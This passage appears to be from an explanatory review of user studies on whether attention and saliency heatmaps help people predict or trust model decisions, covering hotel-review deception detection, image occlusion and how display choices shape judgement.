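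A heatmap can do well on the same score without being faithful to the model. A blurred spot in the middle of every photograph, unrelated to the model's calculations, scored 2.35 because the model tended to answer correctly when the relevant object was near the centre. Ray and colleagues also made an artificial map that put the spot in the centre when the second network predicted a right answer and placed attention at random when it predicted a wrong one. That map scored 14.51. It closely resembles the useful but unfaithful heatmap that Jacovi and Goldberg had imagined.

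#### Predicting the effect of hiding part of an image

In *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020), Shitole, Li and colleagues showed 100 participants two copies of a photograph with different parts hidden and asked which copy an image classifier would assign to the original class with more confidence. The classifier was VGG, a convolutional network. Their method, structured attention graphs, uses no attention weights despite its name.

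Researchers divided each photograph into 49 patches and searched for small groups of patches that alone gave at least 90% of the classifier's original confidence. For 80% of the photographs, ten patches or fewer were enough, and some photographs had several such groups. A goldfinch, for instance, might be recognisable from any of three separate regions. A single heatmap gives each patch one shade, so it can't show that any one of those regions is enough on its own.

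Their graph starts from several of these regions and shows how the model's confidence falls as patches are removed. Participants who saw it answered significantly more questions correctly than those who saw either of two ordinary saliency maps. The graph had an advantage because the questions were about hiding patches, and it showed the results of doing so. The result still suggests that people can learn to predict a model's behavior if the explanation includes the effects of changing the input, which an attention heatmap leaves out.

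### Highlighted words and fake hotel reviews

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) measured how well people and a model made decisions together on a task that people do badly, judging whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed there. The highlights came from a linear classifier, not from attention. The classifier gives each word in its vocabulary a fixed coefficient, and the words with the largest coefficients, positive or negative, were highlighted darkest. It was right 87% of the time.

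Lai and Tan recruited 80 crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, for each version of the display. Each worker judged 20 reviews.

| What participants saw | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1 |
| Review and predicted label | 61.9 |
| Review, predicted label and similar example reviews | 69.7 |
| Review, predicted label and heatmap | 72.5 |
| Review, predicted label and a statement that the model is 87% accurate | 74.6 |

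A heatmap without the label helped only slightly. With the label, it added more than ten points, almost as much as the statement about accuracy did. This is one of the larger benefits reported for a heatmap, but it probably came from trust more than understanding.

Participants who saw the label and the heatmap agreed with the model 78.7% of the time. If they had agreed at that rate whether or not the model was right, their accuracy would have been 71% by the formula above, close to the 72.5% they achieved. Their ability to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones can therefore account for only one or two percentage points of their accuracy.

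Lai and Tan also tested heatmaps that highlighted random words. People who saw these followed the model 73.4% of the time, still more often than people who saw only the label. By the same formula, they would be right about 67% of the time. The real heatmap raised trust significantly more than the random one, so its content mattered, but random highlights produced part of the effect.

Accuracy figures can mislead people too. When Lai and Tan told participants that the model was only 50% accurate, no better than chance, they still followed it more than participants who were told nothing about its accuracy. Adding that this meant "correct 5 out of 10 times" removed most of the effect.

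#### Attention against signed highlights

Two years later, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, used the same reviews to test attention weights directly. They highlighted the ten words that BERT's CLS token weighted most in the last layer, averaged over its 12 heads. They also highlighted the ten most important words according to LIME, which changes the input many times and fits a simple linear model to the results. LIME's highlights were more effective than attention's.

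LIME has an advantage over attention because its scores have a sign, so the display could show words that suggest a fake review in red and words that suggest a genuine one in green. Attention weights are never negative, so all ten words had the same colour. A review full of red words makes the model's prediction almost obvious, and in the earlier study the prediction helped people most. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether LIME found better words or only revealed the prediction.

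BERT was more accurate than the linear classifier (90.9% against 86.3%), but people did better with explanations from the linear classifier. Those explanations may have been easier to learn because each word always counts the same way in a linear classifier.

The word "Chicago" shows why highlights alone were so hard to use. In these data, it suggests a fake review, because people who invent a stay tend to name the city instead of a particular place in it. A reader can't work this out from the highlight alone. Lai, Liu and Tan distinguish tasks in which a model imitates people, such as recognising objects, from tasks in which it finds patterns that people don't know. In an imitation task, a reader can check a highlight against common sense, but in a discovery task, common sense may lead the reader to reject a correct highlight.

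They therefore trained people before the test, with written guidelines or with examples that included the model's explanations. Training alone raised accuracy to about 60%, and adding highlights or labels during the test raised it above 70%. People were still much less accurate than the model, and the best results were no better than in the earlier study without training.

### How the drawing changes the judgement

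Before people can reason from a heatmap, they have to decide what it marks. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, studied that step using Grad-CAM maps from a convolutional network, not attention maps. In each of 60 trials, a participant saw a photograph with an outlined object and nine versions of the same map, which differed only in display settings, and picked every version they thought captured the object well. Of the 90 participants, 30 saw heatmaps, 30 saw contour lines and 30 saw masks that show or hide each pixel.

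Zhao and colleagues chose maps that fitted the objects imperfectly. Participants accepted an average of 3.59 of the nine versions when the map spread beyond the object, but only 2.41 when it covered too little of it. They seemed to accept extra area as long as the map included the object. This tolerance favours the enlarged attention maps of vision transformers, whose bright areas tend to spread past an object's edges.

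The drawing style also affected how many versions participants accepted. For maps that spread too far, they accepted an average of 4.24 versions drawn with contours and 3.90 drawn as heatmaps, but only 2.63 drawn as masks. Viewers can dismiss a dim region of a heatmap as unimportant, but a mask doesn't show which regions matter less. One participant accepted six versions of a polar bear map drawn as a heatmap, while another accepted only three when the same map was drawn as a mask.

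Participants also accepted maps with values concentrated in a few clear regions more often than maps with many scattered values, particularly when the map spread beyond the object. People can therefore favor a sharper-looking map even if it does not explain the model any better.

A designer can influence the judgement further by choosing where the colour scale starts. Raising the lowest value that gets a visible colour shrinks the bright area. Participants preferred higher cut-offs for maps that spread too far and lower ones for maps that covered too little. Zhao and colleagues built a prototype that predicts which settings viewers will accept for a given map. It could help a designer avoid misleading displays, but someone could also use it to make a poor map look well aligned.

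This matters because people use the map to draw conclusions about the model. Suppose the map highlights a beagle and some grass, and the model predicts "grass". A viewer who thinks the map fits the dog well will probably conclude that the model predicted "beagle".

Changing the colours had a less clear effect. In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) showed 455 crowd workers heatmaps in three colour scales. Two ran from blue to red, and the third, Cividis, was designed for people with colour vision deficiency. Participants judged whether the classifier's prediction was correct. The heatmaps came from LRP, Grad-CAM and LIME, not attention weights.

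They were right 51.4% of the time, close to chance, but their average confidence was 73%. They gave one of the two answers in 70% of the cases where it was right and 67% of the cases where it was wrong, so their choices barely depended on which answer was right.

The 78 participants who reported a visual impairment were as accurate as the others, but they were less confident and found that the task took more effort. Cividis didn't close these gaps. The gap in confidence was 0.46 with Cividis and 0.30 with one of the blue-to-red scales, on a measure where 0 means no difference between the groups. Labarta and colleagues conclude that colour affects the experience of reading a heatmap but not the result. However, their published tests compare people with and without impairments within each colour scale, so they don't show much about whether one scale would make everyone more accurate. Any benefit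 from a better colour scale would also be hard to detect when nearly everyone is guessing.

### Small effects, crowd workers and older models

Ray and colleagues say that most earlier studies of attention maps found no significant improvement in people's ability to predict a model's performance, and some found slight harm. Their own averaged attention map fits that pattern. The larger gains came from adding information that attention weights lack, such as the predicted label, the sign of each word's effect, a forecast of errors or the results of hiding patches.

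Most participants in the larger experiments were crowd workers, who are easy to recruit in the hundreds but have little at stake. Lai and Tan paid five cents per review, plus two cents for a correct answer. A radiologist has more knowledge to check a heatmap against and more reason to look for errors, and might use the same map quite differently. Carvallo and colleagues' experts were closer to real users, but there were only five.

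The models are also small or old by current standards, and almost all of them choose from a fixed list of labels or answers. A chatbot's 300-word answer has 300 rows of attention weights in every head. Before recruiting readers, researchers studying such a model would have to choose which rows and heads to show and whether to hide attention sinks.

A test of whether heatmaps help people would also need a task in which attention could be useful, such as checking whether a source supports a sentence that the model has written. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method could supply the highlights, though they evaluated it by removing text, not with readers. An experiment could ask people to find unsupported sentences using those highlights, random highlights or no highlights. Comparing random highlights with none would show how much of any benefit came merely from the extra trust that Lai and Tan observed.
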